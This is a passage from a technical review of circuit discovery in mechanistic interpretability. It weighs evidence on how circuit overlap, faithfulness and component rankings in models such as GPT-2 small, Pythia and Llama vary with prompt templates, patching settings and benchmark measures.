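The largest differences appear when the sentence structure changes. Wu and colleagues scored all edges and extracted a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts, which used different templates for the same task. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. They also found template-dependent circuits for IOI and in Pythia-160M.

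The templates differ in wording and in how far the noun is from the verb it determines. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the model has to carry the grammatical number of "senators" from near the start of the sentence to the end. In "The teachers the parent", the noun that determines the next verb is the last word, so attention heads don't need to move its number from an earlier position. Both sentences count as subject-verb agreement, but the model probably doesn't use all the same edges for both.

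The circuits for these two prompts have 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126, so they share about 164 edges. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 17. Wu and colleagues also ran each prompt with the other prompt's circuit and measured the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the incorrect ones.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
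|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The circuit from the second prompt works fairly well on the first, but the circuit from the first has a negative score on the second. Wu and colleagues interpret this as the circuit pushing the model in the wrong direction. However, they fix all edges outside the circuit at their corrupted values, and the corrupted prompt favours the wrong verb form, so a circuit with no effect would probably also score negative. Without the corrupted run's score for comparison, the result shows that the circuit fails to transfer but not that it reverses the behaviour.

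Almost no overlap between templates is an extreme case. In small transformers trained on code, Wu and colleagues compared templates for two tasks, choosing the right closing quotation mark and predicting what follows "else" or "elif". With about 5% of edges in each circuit, the average Jaccard index between templates was 0.21 to 0.45, depending on the model and task, compared with about 0.03 expected by chance. For comparison, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports results for models trained to answer in two different ways depending on a cue. The index was 0.79 between samples with the same cue and 0.21 between samples with different cues.

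*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* found a similar dependence on templates without using patching. Its method traces the signals that cause each head to attend where it does, and builds a separate IOI circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters according to whether the indirect object comes before or after the subject ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary", where John is the giver). The rest of the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits clustered by wording instead.

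The name mover L9H9 appears in both GPT-2 clusters but receives very different signals. When the indirect object comes second, earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, L9H9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. L9H9 could have the same place in a ranking of heads for both name orders, which would hide this difference, but the difference might show up in a ranking of edges.

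A task with an unlimited number of templates may need only a limited number of circuits. Wu and colleagues argue that unlimited templates may make it impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, but in their agreement data, the circuits for 30 templates in GPT-2 small formed only two clearly separated groups. If most new templates also fell into these groups, two circuits could cover much of the task. Researchers could test this by leaving out some templates and checking whether the circuits from the others still work on them.

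### Why paraphrases can agree when templates do not

The mean Jaccard index of 0.80 for paraphrases can be consistent with the near-zero overlap between groups of templates, because the two studies selected circuits differently. Méloux and colleagues averaged each edge's scores over a whole dataset before selecting a circuit, whereas Wu and colleagues selected a circuit for every prompt. Averages can agree even if the circuits for individual prompts differ.

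Suppose template A uses edges a₁, a₂ and a₃, with effects of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and template B uses b₁, b₂ and b₃, with effects of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Each edge affects only its own template.

| Share of prompts from A | Average scores of a₁, a₂, a₃ | Average scores of b₁, b₂, b₃ | Top three edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00, 0.80, 0.60 | 0, 0, 0 | a₁, a₂, a₃ |
| 80% | 0.80, 0.64, 0.48 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.10 | a₁, a₂, a₃ |
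| 50% | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.25 | a₁, b₁, a₂ |
| 0% | 0, 0, 0 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 | b₁, b₂, b₃ |

Any two datasets with half their prompts from each template give the same top three edges, so their Jaccard index is 1. The circuits for one prompt from template A and one from template B have an index of 0. The result also depends on the mix of templates, because the circuits from the 80% and 50% mixtures share only two of four edges. A paraphrased dataset with the same mix would give a stable average but would not show how the templates differ.

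How much the prompt changes also matters. A paraphrase can leave the important words in the same order, but different agreement templates can move the relevant noun or add a clause. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase their agreement prompts, so their average excludes the task for which Wu and colleagues found the clearest separation in GPT-2 small.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, averaged edge scores over 600 prompts, as in the paraphrase experiment, but compared deliberately different variants of a task, such as IOI sentences with two or three people. They tested four tasks in three models, kept the top 5% of edges as each variant's circuit, and checked whether that circuit still worked on the other variant. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86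 and in neither for 7.

The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that did not transfer. These medians are well below the average for paraphrases but far above zero, so averaging does not remove the differences between variants. Overlap also only weakly predicts whether a circuit will transfer, since the medians for two-way and one-way transfer are almost the same.

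Circuits can differ more when the prompt variants are further apart. One task gives the model a list of objects and their boxes and asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The overlap between circuits was 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth.

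Heads may be more consistent across prompts than edges are. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that give examples of a task with prompts that describe it in words. For tasks such as naming a country's capital, the two styles shared an average of 73% of the heads that the study associates with representing the task. This fits the results for L9H9, since a model can use the same head on different prompts while that head receives different inputs.

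### What more prompts can remove

More prompts reduce sampling error but not real differences between templates. Suppose a component's average effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of σ_T, and its effect varies between prompts within a template with a standard deviation of σ_P. For T randomly chosen templates with m independent prompts each, the standard error of the overall average is

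SE = √(σ_T²/T + σ_P²/(Tm)).

With invented values of σ_T = 0.3 and σ_P = 0.5, the result is:

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 300 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 200 | 3,000 | 0.078 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 0.048 |

Using ten times as many prompts from the same 15 templates barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 300 prompts over 60 templates reduces it by about 40%. This assumes that the task includes templates beyond those in the dataset. If the researcher only wants the average over the 15 templates, σ_T does not add to the error, and adding prompts from those templates is enough to reduce it.

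If a model uses different circuits for different templates, a larger dataset with more templates only gives a more precise average over those circuits. Rai and colleagues combined equal numbers of addition problems and box questions and found one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit for the box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition. High faithfulness on a mixed dataset therefore does not show that the model uses the same circuit for every prompt.

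Researchers can avoid this by calculating a separate ranking for each template before averaging. When the relevant groups are unknown, Rai and colleagues suggest clustering the prompts by their edge scores. Clustering worked best for the seven pairs of variants whose circuits did not transfer in either direction. In five of these pairs, circuits from different clusters worked at least partly on different variants, compared with two pairs for random groups. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random groups.

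## Changing several choices at once, on several tasks

Changing one setting at a time can miss differences that appear only with certain combinations of settings. For IOI in GPT-2 small, noising and denoising produce almost the same ranking of heads when the corruption swaps names, but very different rankings when it uses three unrelated names. A researcher who compared the two directions only with swapped names would conclude that the direction hardly matters.

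Multiverse analysis avoids this by running every defensible combination of choices and reporting all the results. Mahale credits the idea to Steegen and colleagues, who proposed it in 2016. The results are usually displayed as a specification curve, which Mahale credits to Simonsohn and colleagues. The curve sorts the combinations by result and marks which choices produced each one.

For example, a researcher could rank components with three corruptions, two metrics, two patching directions, three node sets and two averaging rules, which makes

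3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 rankings.

The node sets might be heads alone, heads with MLP blocks, and heads patched only at the last token. The 72 rankings need only 12 sets of patched runs, because both metrics and both averaging rules can use the same runs, and the scores for heads alone are already among those for heads with MLP blocks.

A head in the top ten of 70 of these rankings is among the strongest however the researcher measures it. Appearing in the top ten of only 30 is not enough to support that claim, although it is far more than the five or so appearances expected by chance. If all 30 rankings use noising, they support a claim about what the intact model would lose without the head. If they are spread across all the settings, it is hard to say what the head's high rank depends on.

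### 15,840 combinations on one task

Mahale applied this approach to circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how they reach decisions, and Mahale wanted to know whether two analysts using the same software would write compatible accounts. Mahale fixed the options and decision rules before the main run.

| Choice | Options | Drop in disagreement when fixed (percentage points) |
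|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging a circuit | 4 | 13.8 |
| Ablation method | 7 | 3.0 |
| Discovery objective, used to score edges | 7, of which 6 ran | 3.0 |
| Size threshold | 3 | 2.5 |
| Corrupted prompts | 4, for the five ablation methods that use them | 2.2 |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 0.8 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 0.1 |

All the edge scores came from gradient-based estimates. The six objectives that ran produced 1,320 scored lists of edges. The metrics and thresholds determined how many edges to keep from each list, which gave 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, leaving 7,561 circuits.

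Mahale used a fixed program to convert each circuit into a short statement of where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the circuits, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. Mahale regards these two as contradictory.

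Fixing the metric reduced disagreement the most, but only to 59.4%. This figure mostly reflects one metric, comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit. Comprehensiveness yielded a circuit in 3,947 of 3,960 combinations, compared with 877 for sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for about 77% of the pairs of circuits that share a metric.

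The study can't show which choices change a ranking most, because it compares selected edges and the statements derived from them, not complete rankings. It also ranks only edges, so it doesn't test the choice between heads, neurons and edges. Which choices matter most also depends on the outcome analysed. When Mahale analysed circuit size instead of the statements, the interaction between ablation method and corruption explained 78.8% of the variance and the metric only 0.7%. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026), which concerns multiverse analysis in general, proposes checking whether different ways of ranking the choices by importance agree, and whether each ranking of the choices remains stable after one choice is fixed.

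### How much of the disagreement comes from circuit size

The circuits in Mahale's study have between 10 and 10,000 edges. The Jaccard index of a 10-edge and a 10,000-edge circuit cannot exceed 0.001, even if the larger one contains the smaller.

The number of circuits of each size is enough to calculate how much the circuits would overlap if all 7,561 came from one ranking cut at different points. The median Jaccard index would be 0.05, close to the 0.04 that Mahale found, and the mean would be 0.29, about twice the observed 0.14. The observed mean is therefore evidence that the underlying rankings differ, but differences in size alone would produce a median almost as low as the observed one.

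Circuit size also explains much of the apparent contradiction between early and late layers. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement, which, judging from the counts, was "early layers, distributed". They make up 87% of the circuits behind that statement. Random circuits of these sizes also always led to a single statement, so the result provides little evidence about IOI. A single ranking with late-layer edges at the top and many early-layer edges further down could produce both the early-layer and late-layer statements.

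Comparing only circuits of equal size removes this problem:

| Edges | Number of circuits | Disagreement between circuits | Disagreement between random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Over all pairs of equal size, disagreement falls to 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits. But more than a third of these equal-size pairs consist of 10,000-edge circuits, which always agree. At every size from 10 to 2,000 edges, disagreement is between 34% and 58%, so it is still substantial for circuits small enough to study by hand.

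However, many of the smallest circuits can't do the task alone. Accuracy rises with circuit size from 51%, about the same as guessing between the two names, to 95%. A third of all the circuits have only 10 edges, so much of the disagreement is among circuits that don't work on their own. Such a circuit can still pass the comprehensiveness test, because removing a few edges may hurt the model's performance even if those edges are useless without the rest of the model.

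Mahale also checked whether the circuits succeed on the same prompts. The circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

The study covers one model and one task, so it does not show whether the same choices matter elsewhere. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M and designed a second task, but had run neither by August 2026. The software also lacks optimal ablation. The 73.2% is an average over pairs, so an additional option could lower it by producing mostly the most common statement. The omission therefore does not justify Mahale's description of the figure as a lower bound.

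### Seven configurations on three tasks

Méloux and colleagues tested fewer settings but more tasks. Their baseline configuration for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct uses EAP-IG, sums the scores over prompts and replaces activations with those from corrupted prompts. Each of the other six configurations changes one of these choices. The table gives the Jaccard index with the median circuit, with the number of edges in parentheses. On each task, the median circuit is identical to at least one of the seven circuits.

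| Configuration | Greater-than | IOI | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting configuration | 0.571 (16) | 0.182 (7) | 1.000 (25) |
| Median over prompts | 0.086 (10) | 1.000 (6) | 0.840 (21) |
| Mean activity | 1.000 (28) | 0.182 (7) | 0.960 (24) |
| Mean activity at each position | 0.298 (33) | 1.000 (6) | 0.808 (22) |
| EAP | 0.417 (23) | 0.286 (3) | 0.536 (18) |
| EAP-IG on activations instead of inputs | 0.098 (17) | 0.125 (12) | 0.531 (24) |
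| Gradients at the two endpoints only | 0.419 (16) | 0.071 (9) | 0.577 (16) |
| Circuit error, all configurations | 0.19–0.41 | 0.69–0.82 | 0.73–0.76 |

The choice that matters most depends on the task. On agreement, changing the gradient estimate reduces the overlap to between 0.53 and 0.58, while the other changes leave it above 0.8. On greater-than, the averaging rule has a large effect. The starting circuit's 16 edges all lie inside the 28-edge median circuit, which gives an overlap of 16/28 = 0.571. Taking the median over prompts instead gives a 10-edge circuit that shares only three edges with the 28-edge circuit, and so at most three with the starting circuit.

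For IOI, an index of 0.071 means that a six-edge circuit and a nine-edge circuit share one edge. Such low values are weaker evidence of instability, because much of the disagreement is among circuits that perform poorly. Their circuit error, the share of prompts on which a circuit's prediction differs from the full model's, is at least 0.69. The circuits for the agreement task fail about as often but overlap much more, so overlap is not evidence that circuits work.

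The errors on greater-than are lower, at about 0.20 for six of the seven configurations. But all five that use corrupted activity have the same error and the same KL divergence to two digits, although some of them share few edges. This could happen if the selected edges barely affect the output, so that the score mostly reflects the activity substituted everywhere else. Scoring an empty circuit would test this. Differences in the substituted activity also seem to affect the score on IOI, where two configurations select the same six edges but have errors of 0.69 and 0.82.

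In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits have errors of only 0.10 to 0.14, but their overlap with the median circuit ranges from 0.042 to 1.000. Changing the averaging rule or the replacement has little effect, with an index of at least 0.78, while changing the gradient estimate can leave only one edge in common. This is better evidence that settings matter for circuits that work, but it is not conclusive, because a one-edge circuit has an error of 0.06 on the agreement task in the same model.

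For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B without instruction tuning, an index of 0.016 reflects only a difference in circuit size, because one configuration selected 448 edges, including all seven in the median circuit.

### Edges and components that recur

Méloux and colleagues also varied resampling, averaging, replacement, estimator and pruning together for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Across 330 circuits, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared at all. Of these, 231 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits and 94 in at least 30%, but none appeared in every circuit. The most frequent were:

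| Edge | Share of circuits |
|---|---|
| MLP 10 to the logits | 91.5% |
| MLP 9 to MLP 10 | 89.1% |
| L9H9 to the logits | 83.9% |
| MLP 3 to MLP 4 | 83.0% |
| L8H3 to the queries of L9H9 | 79.7% |

Four of the five edges connect components in the layers where Hanna and colleagues manually located the greater-than circuit. The settings thus share some of the main edges, even though the complete circuits differ. All the estimators use gradients, so they may also share errors.

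In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) uses such counts to sort edges. An edge is core if every configuration keeps it, contingent if at least half do, and noise otherwise. The configurations differ only in the thresholds used to prune a graph of learned features for a single prompt. With nine configurations, the mean Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B.

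Parekh warns that nested configurations make the core trivial. If the configurations keep the top 10, 20 and 50 edges of one ranking, the edges they all keep are the top 10. Parekh therefore combines a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold, and the reverse, so that no circuit contains all the others. In a check on 20 prompts, patching the features in the core moved the output towards the other prompt's answer by 19.4 logits on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random features.

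An edge that survives many thresholds is not necessarily important. In one of Parekh's analyses, the rank correlation between how often an edge survived and its effect when ablated was only 0.29. In another test, edges that survived all 25 thresholds had about 70 times the average influence of those that survived one, so the survival count partly repeats the score that the thresholds were applied to.

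Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods differ more from each other. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, the attention output of layer 24 ranks first by exact patching in both directions, and EAP-IG also flags this layer. The experiment used 71 prompt pairs with similar formatting, so it supports a claim about those prompts more than one about the model's time preferences in general.

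### Whether the best method changes with the task

The MIB benchmark by Mueller and colleagues compares ranking methods by how faithful their circuits are at different sizes. It keeps the highest-ranked edges or nodes, patches the rest, and calculates

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(full model) − m(empty)],

where m is the logit difference and "empty" means that every component is patched. A value of 1 matches the full model. The benchmark repeats this at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

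These are the CMD results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, activity from other prompts | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP, mean activity | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Random order | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

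EAP-IG on activations is the best of these methods on multiple choice and the worst on both sets of science questions. The benefit of replacing activations with those from other prompts instead of the mean also varies by task and is largest on the easy questions. The benchmark favours this kind of replacement because its evaluation uses the same kind. As *CircuitKIT* notes, results from papers that use different replacements are therefore not comparable.

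Exact edge patching varies even more. It has the best score for IOI in GPT-2 small (0.02), but scores 0.49 for IOI and 0.56 for multiple choice in Qwen-2.5, not far below the 0.72 and 0.73 of a random order. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they ran it on fewer examples and because the effects of single edges do not always predict their joint effect.

Later results show a more consistent winner, but only by one measure. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that relevance patching has the best CMD on three of the five Llama tasks and the second-best on the other two. By September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* ranked first on the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, and it led on every combination of model and task.

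Circuits that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits produce, on average, a logit difference several times that of the full model, probably because they leave out components that work against the right answer. Such a ranking is useful for finding components that favor the right answer, but it describes the whole model's behavior poorly.

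Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the method from *Matryoshka attribution* with their own from *Slaying the Hydra* on the twelve model-task combinations. CMD averaged about 0.24 for their circuits and 0.92 for the *Matryoshka attribution* circuits, but the *Matryoshka attribution* circuits had the higher CPR. Which method does best across tasks therefore depends on whether exceeding the full model counts as success.

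The patching direction has a large effect on the same benchmark. In node rankings, *Matryoshka attribution* beat exact noising by an average of 0.92 CPR, exact denoising by 1.78 and a random order by 1.79, so denoising did about as well as a random order. One likely reason is that denoising gives a late head its clean output directly, whereas in the evaluation the head has to compute its output from the remaining inputs. If the ranking puts the earlier components that the head depends on near the bottom, a small circuit will lack them.

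Methods with similar scores can also produce different rankings. For IOI in GPT-2 small, five methods, including EAP and both versions of EAP-IG, have a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03. But in experiments by Méloux and colleagues on the same model and task, the 20-edge circuit from EAP-IG on inputs shares only nine edges with the circuit from EAP and one with the circuit from EAP-IG on activations.

CMD can miss such differences because it measures area on a linear scale. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges, or about 325 in GPT-2 small, account for less than a hundredth of the range. Two methods could disagree completely about the first 300 edges and still get nearly the same score. *Matryoshka attribution* proposes a logarithmic measure that gives small circuits more weight. On that measure, its lead over integrated gradients disappears for some kinds of component.

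### Proposed reporting practice and objections

Méloux and colleagues recommend publishing stability results with every circuit, using at least 100 bootstrap resamples and a provisional minimum of 0.8 for the mean Jaccard index. They also recommend analyzing sensitivity to the settings and disclosing when a mechanism appears only under particular settings.

Mahale's protocol adds a list of defensible options, each with a citation, and a fixed rule for turning circuits into claims. The researcher then reports what share of the combinations supports the most common claim, and how many combinations gave no result. Even the most lenient level requires a share of at least 80%, but the IOI circuits reached only 41%.

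The amount of computation is often manageable. Bootstrapping requires no new patching runs if the researcher has saved each component's score on every prompt, but new corruptions, directions and components do.

The 0.8 threshold is harder to defend. In the bootstrap tests by Méloux and colleagues, only the one-edge circuit met it. The threshold is also stricter for small circuits. If two circuits of n edges differ by one edge, their Jaccard index is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is below 0.8 when n is less than 9. Two 200-edge circuits can differ by 22 edges and still meet the threshold.

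Larger sets of components can reach the threshold. *RACE* (2026) selected neurons in Qwen3-4B using 100 programming problems and compared them with those selected using all 378. The Jaccard index was 0.82 to 0.88 for MLP neurons and 0.90 to 0.93 in the attention modules. These figures overstate the agreement between independent samples, because the 100 problems are part of the 378.

Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that the Jaccard index counts every edge equally. Two circuits could share the few edges with the largest effects but differ in many weak ones. Weighting edges by their scores would reveal this stable core, but errors in the scores would then affect the measure of stability.

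The share of combinations that support a claim depends on which options the researcher includes. Suppose the head is in the top ten in 30 of the 72 rankings, and 24 of those 30 use the same corruption. Adding two near-identical versions of that corruption would raise the head's share from 42% to 65% (78 of 120 rankings) without any real new evidence. Reporting results separately for each option shows when most of the support comes from one of them.

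Fixing the choices in advance prevents a researcher from trying many settings and publishing the most convenient one. This fits poorly with the usual practice of repeatedly patching and revising the setup, but researchers could explore freely on one set of prompts, then fix the configuration and test the claim on another. Choices made in advance can still be bad. For example, Mahale's threshold rule left more than half of the combinations without a circuit, and differences in circuit size distorted three of the main results.

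Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, raise a more basic problem with strict overlap thresholds. They cite earlier work in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. Overlap between lists of components therefore cannot show whether a claim about the algorithm is stable, so a researcher making such a claim has to test its stability separately.

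## Whether different rankings mean different mechanisms

A researcher who finds different heads at the top of two rankings may conclude that the model handles the two sets of prompts in different ways. The inference runs as follows:

1. The two rankings differ.
2. A ranking reflects the mechanism, so one mechanism produces one ranking.
3. Therefore the mechanisms differ, or the method has failed.

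The first premise may not hold because estimation noise can make two lists of estimates differ even if the expected scores have the same order. The second premise fails if a model has more connections than it needs for a task. Several subsets of those connections may then carry out the same computation, and tiny differences between prompts can determine which subset a method selects. The conclusion leaves out this possibility, in which the mechanism is the same and neither result is wrong. The computations differ only if the rankings disagree by more than noise and the selected components cannot replace one another.

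The second premise also holds only if both rankings use the same configuration, because noising and denoising can rank the parts of one mechanism differently without error. Even then, a ranking describes only part of a mechanism. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, which patching measures, from causal role, the operation that a component performs. A head that copies a name and a head that directs another head's attention can have the same score.

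### 75 circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests the inference on a task with a fixed rule. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and must output the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with random ones. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the Pythia models' training text, and matched the bands for word length. Each sequence used words from one band or, in a control condition, from all four in proportion to their frequency.

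They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of sequences for each of the five conditions, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band. Removing a circuit's edges and leaving the rest of the model intact reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero.

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
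|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands. The confidence interval for this gap excludes zero in every model, so word frequency affects which edges ACDC selects. But most of the disagreement is also present between circuits from the same band. A researcher with only one circuit per band would have seen an overlap of 0.37 between bands in Pythia-1.4B, with no within-band overlap to compare it to, and could easily have taken it as evidence of specialised mechanisms.

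In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the rarest band of words contained 3.2% of the model's edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common band. Circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. This gap may not reflect different mechanisms. The difference in size probably explains it, because a larger circuit has room for most of the edges in a smaller one.

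### Whether the extra edges are specialised

To find out what the differing edges do, the researchers started with the edges present in all five conditions (the strict core) and added more edges from one band's circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. The ratio of the second gain to the first, which they call transfer efficiency, was 97%. It was 81% in Pythia-70M and at least 93% in the other models. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by no more than 0.03.

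The test probably added every edge outside the strict core, including edges that some other conditions share, although the paper describes the added edges as unique to one condition. The gains equal the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuits, and in another of the paper's analyses, edges unique to one condition contribute almost nothing. The test therefore probably repeats the comparison in the last two columns of the table and adds no separate evidence.

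The strict core alone kept 14% to 71% of the circuits' accuracy, with the lowest share in the largest model. Edges present in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70M parameters. So the circuits' accuracy depends mostly on shared edges, but some of those edges are missing from at least one circuit. The strict core also contains most of the heads known to copy repeated sequences, including every induction head in Pythia-1B.

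The edges unique to one condition are much less stable. Between 87% and 93% of them appeared in only one of the three extractions. Ranking edges by EAP-IG instead put 59% to 84% of these edges below the cutoff for a circuit of the same size, while the core edges were well above it. Much of the disagreement between circuits therefore comes from edges near the cutoff.

The researchers also ran a test that did not use the extracted circuits. They patched the residual stream at the final token of one prompt into a prompt from another band. In the models above 70M, the output followed the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and the result was nearly the same when both prompts came from one band. The patch worked best at late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the stream may already contain the answer. The test is good evidence that the model stores its answer in the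 same form for rare and common words, but weaker evidence that it finds the answer in the same way.

A small accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 remains on the circuit's own band. The paper attributes it to using activity from other prompts as the replacement, because the advantage shrinks to at most 0.012 under zero ablation. But zero ablation leaves the circuits in the three largest models near chance, which would make an advantage hard to detect. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models is 0.048 to 0.069. This is not statistically significant, but it is larger than the advantage the paper tries to explain, so weak specialisation remains possible.

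Word frequency also affects when the models reach their final prediction, regardless of which edges a circuit contains. They reach it at 78% to 90% of their depth for rare words and at 61% to 72% for common words.

### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

A circuit's faithfulness depends on what the researcher leaves intact when testing it. Suppose a head has edges to five later components, and the circuit includes only one of those edges. Edge-level evaluation sends clean activity along that edge and corrupted activity along the other four. Source-level evaluation sends clean activity along all five, because the head is the source of at least one selected edge.

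For the strict core in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy is about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. The difference in Pythia-70M is 22 points. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore recommends evaluating at edge level and treating source-level results as an upper bound.

Source-level evaluation is appropriate for a claim that a set of heads is sufficient, since keeping a head means keeping all its outgoing edges. It is misleading for claims about edges, because it treats two circuits with different edges from the same heads as identical and so cannot show whether the difference matters.

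### A control with two known mechanisms

Finding no specialisation means little unless the tests can detect it when it exists, so the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different answers.

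Seven of the ten models learned both rules. The researchers then ablated the attention heads in layers 1 to 3 and, separately, the MLP blocks in the same layers. In six models, removing the heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLP blocks did the opposite. This established, before any circuit extraction, that the two rules used different components.

In these six models, circuits for the same rule worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. A circuit for one rule was right on 57.7% of the other rule's prompts, and guessing between the two candidate answers would give 50%. The average overlap between circuits for different rules was 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their sizes alone.

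No fixed overlap threshold can separate one mechanism from two, because the overlap from repeated extraction varies. Two mechanisms had an overlap of 0.21, far below the 0.79 from repeated extraction for one rule. Frequency bands in Pythia-1.4B had an overlap of 0.37, not much higher than 0.21, but repeated extraction for one band gave only 0.385.

The control is also an easy case, because one rule depends mainly on attention and the other on MLP blocks. The same tests might fail to distinguish two mechanisms that share most of their components. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions together, so it would not detect that a model used the same edges at different positions for rare and common words.

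The researchers repeated the main analyses on subject-verb agreement, with another 75 circuits for subjects of varying frequency. Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99% across the three frequency bands they could match for word length. Edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in all five models. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits had a statistically significant advantage on their own band (1.9 percentage points). Circuits for rarer subjects were not consistently larger on this task, and they no longer transferred better in four of the five models. This fits the explanation that the earlier asymmetry came from circuit size. The replication did not include the residual-stream swap or the comparison with EAP-IG.

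### Several explanations that pass the same tests

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. The networks were trained on Boolean functions such as exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One XOR network contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour without error. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations, giving roughly 45,000 circuit-interpretation pairs. A search in the other direction, from an algorithm to neurons that implement it, found 159 perfect mappings in the same network. Larger networks had more valid explanations.

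A small invented network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Let the inputs be a and b, and let two neurons compute

u = a + b and v = max(0, a + b − 1),

with output u − 2v. This equals XOR for all four inputs.

| Inputs | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

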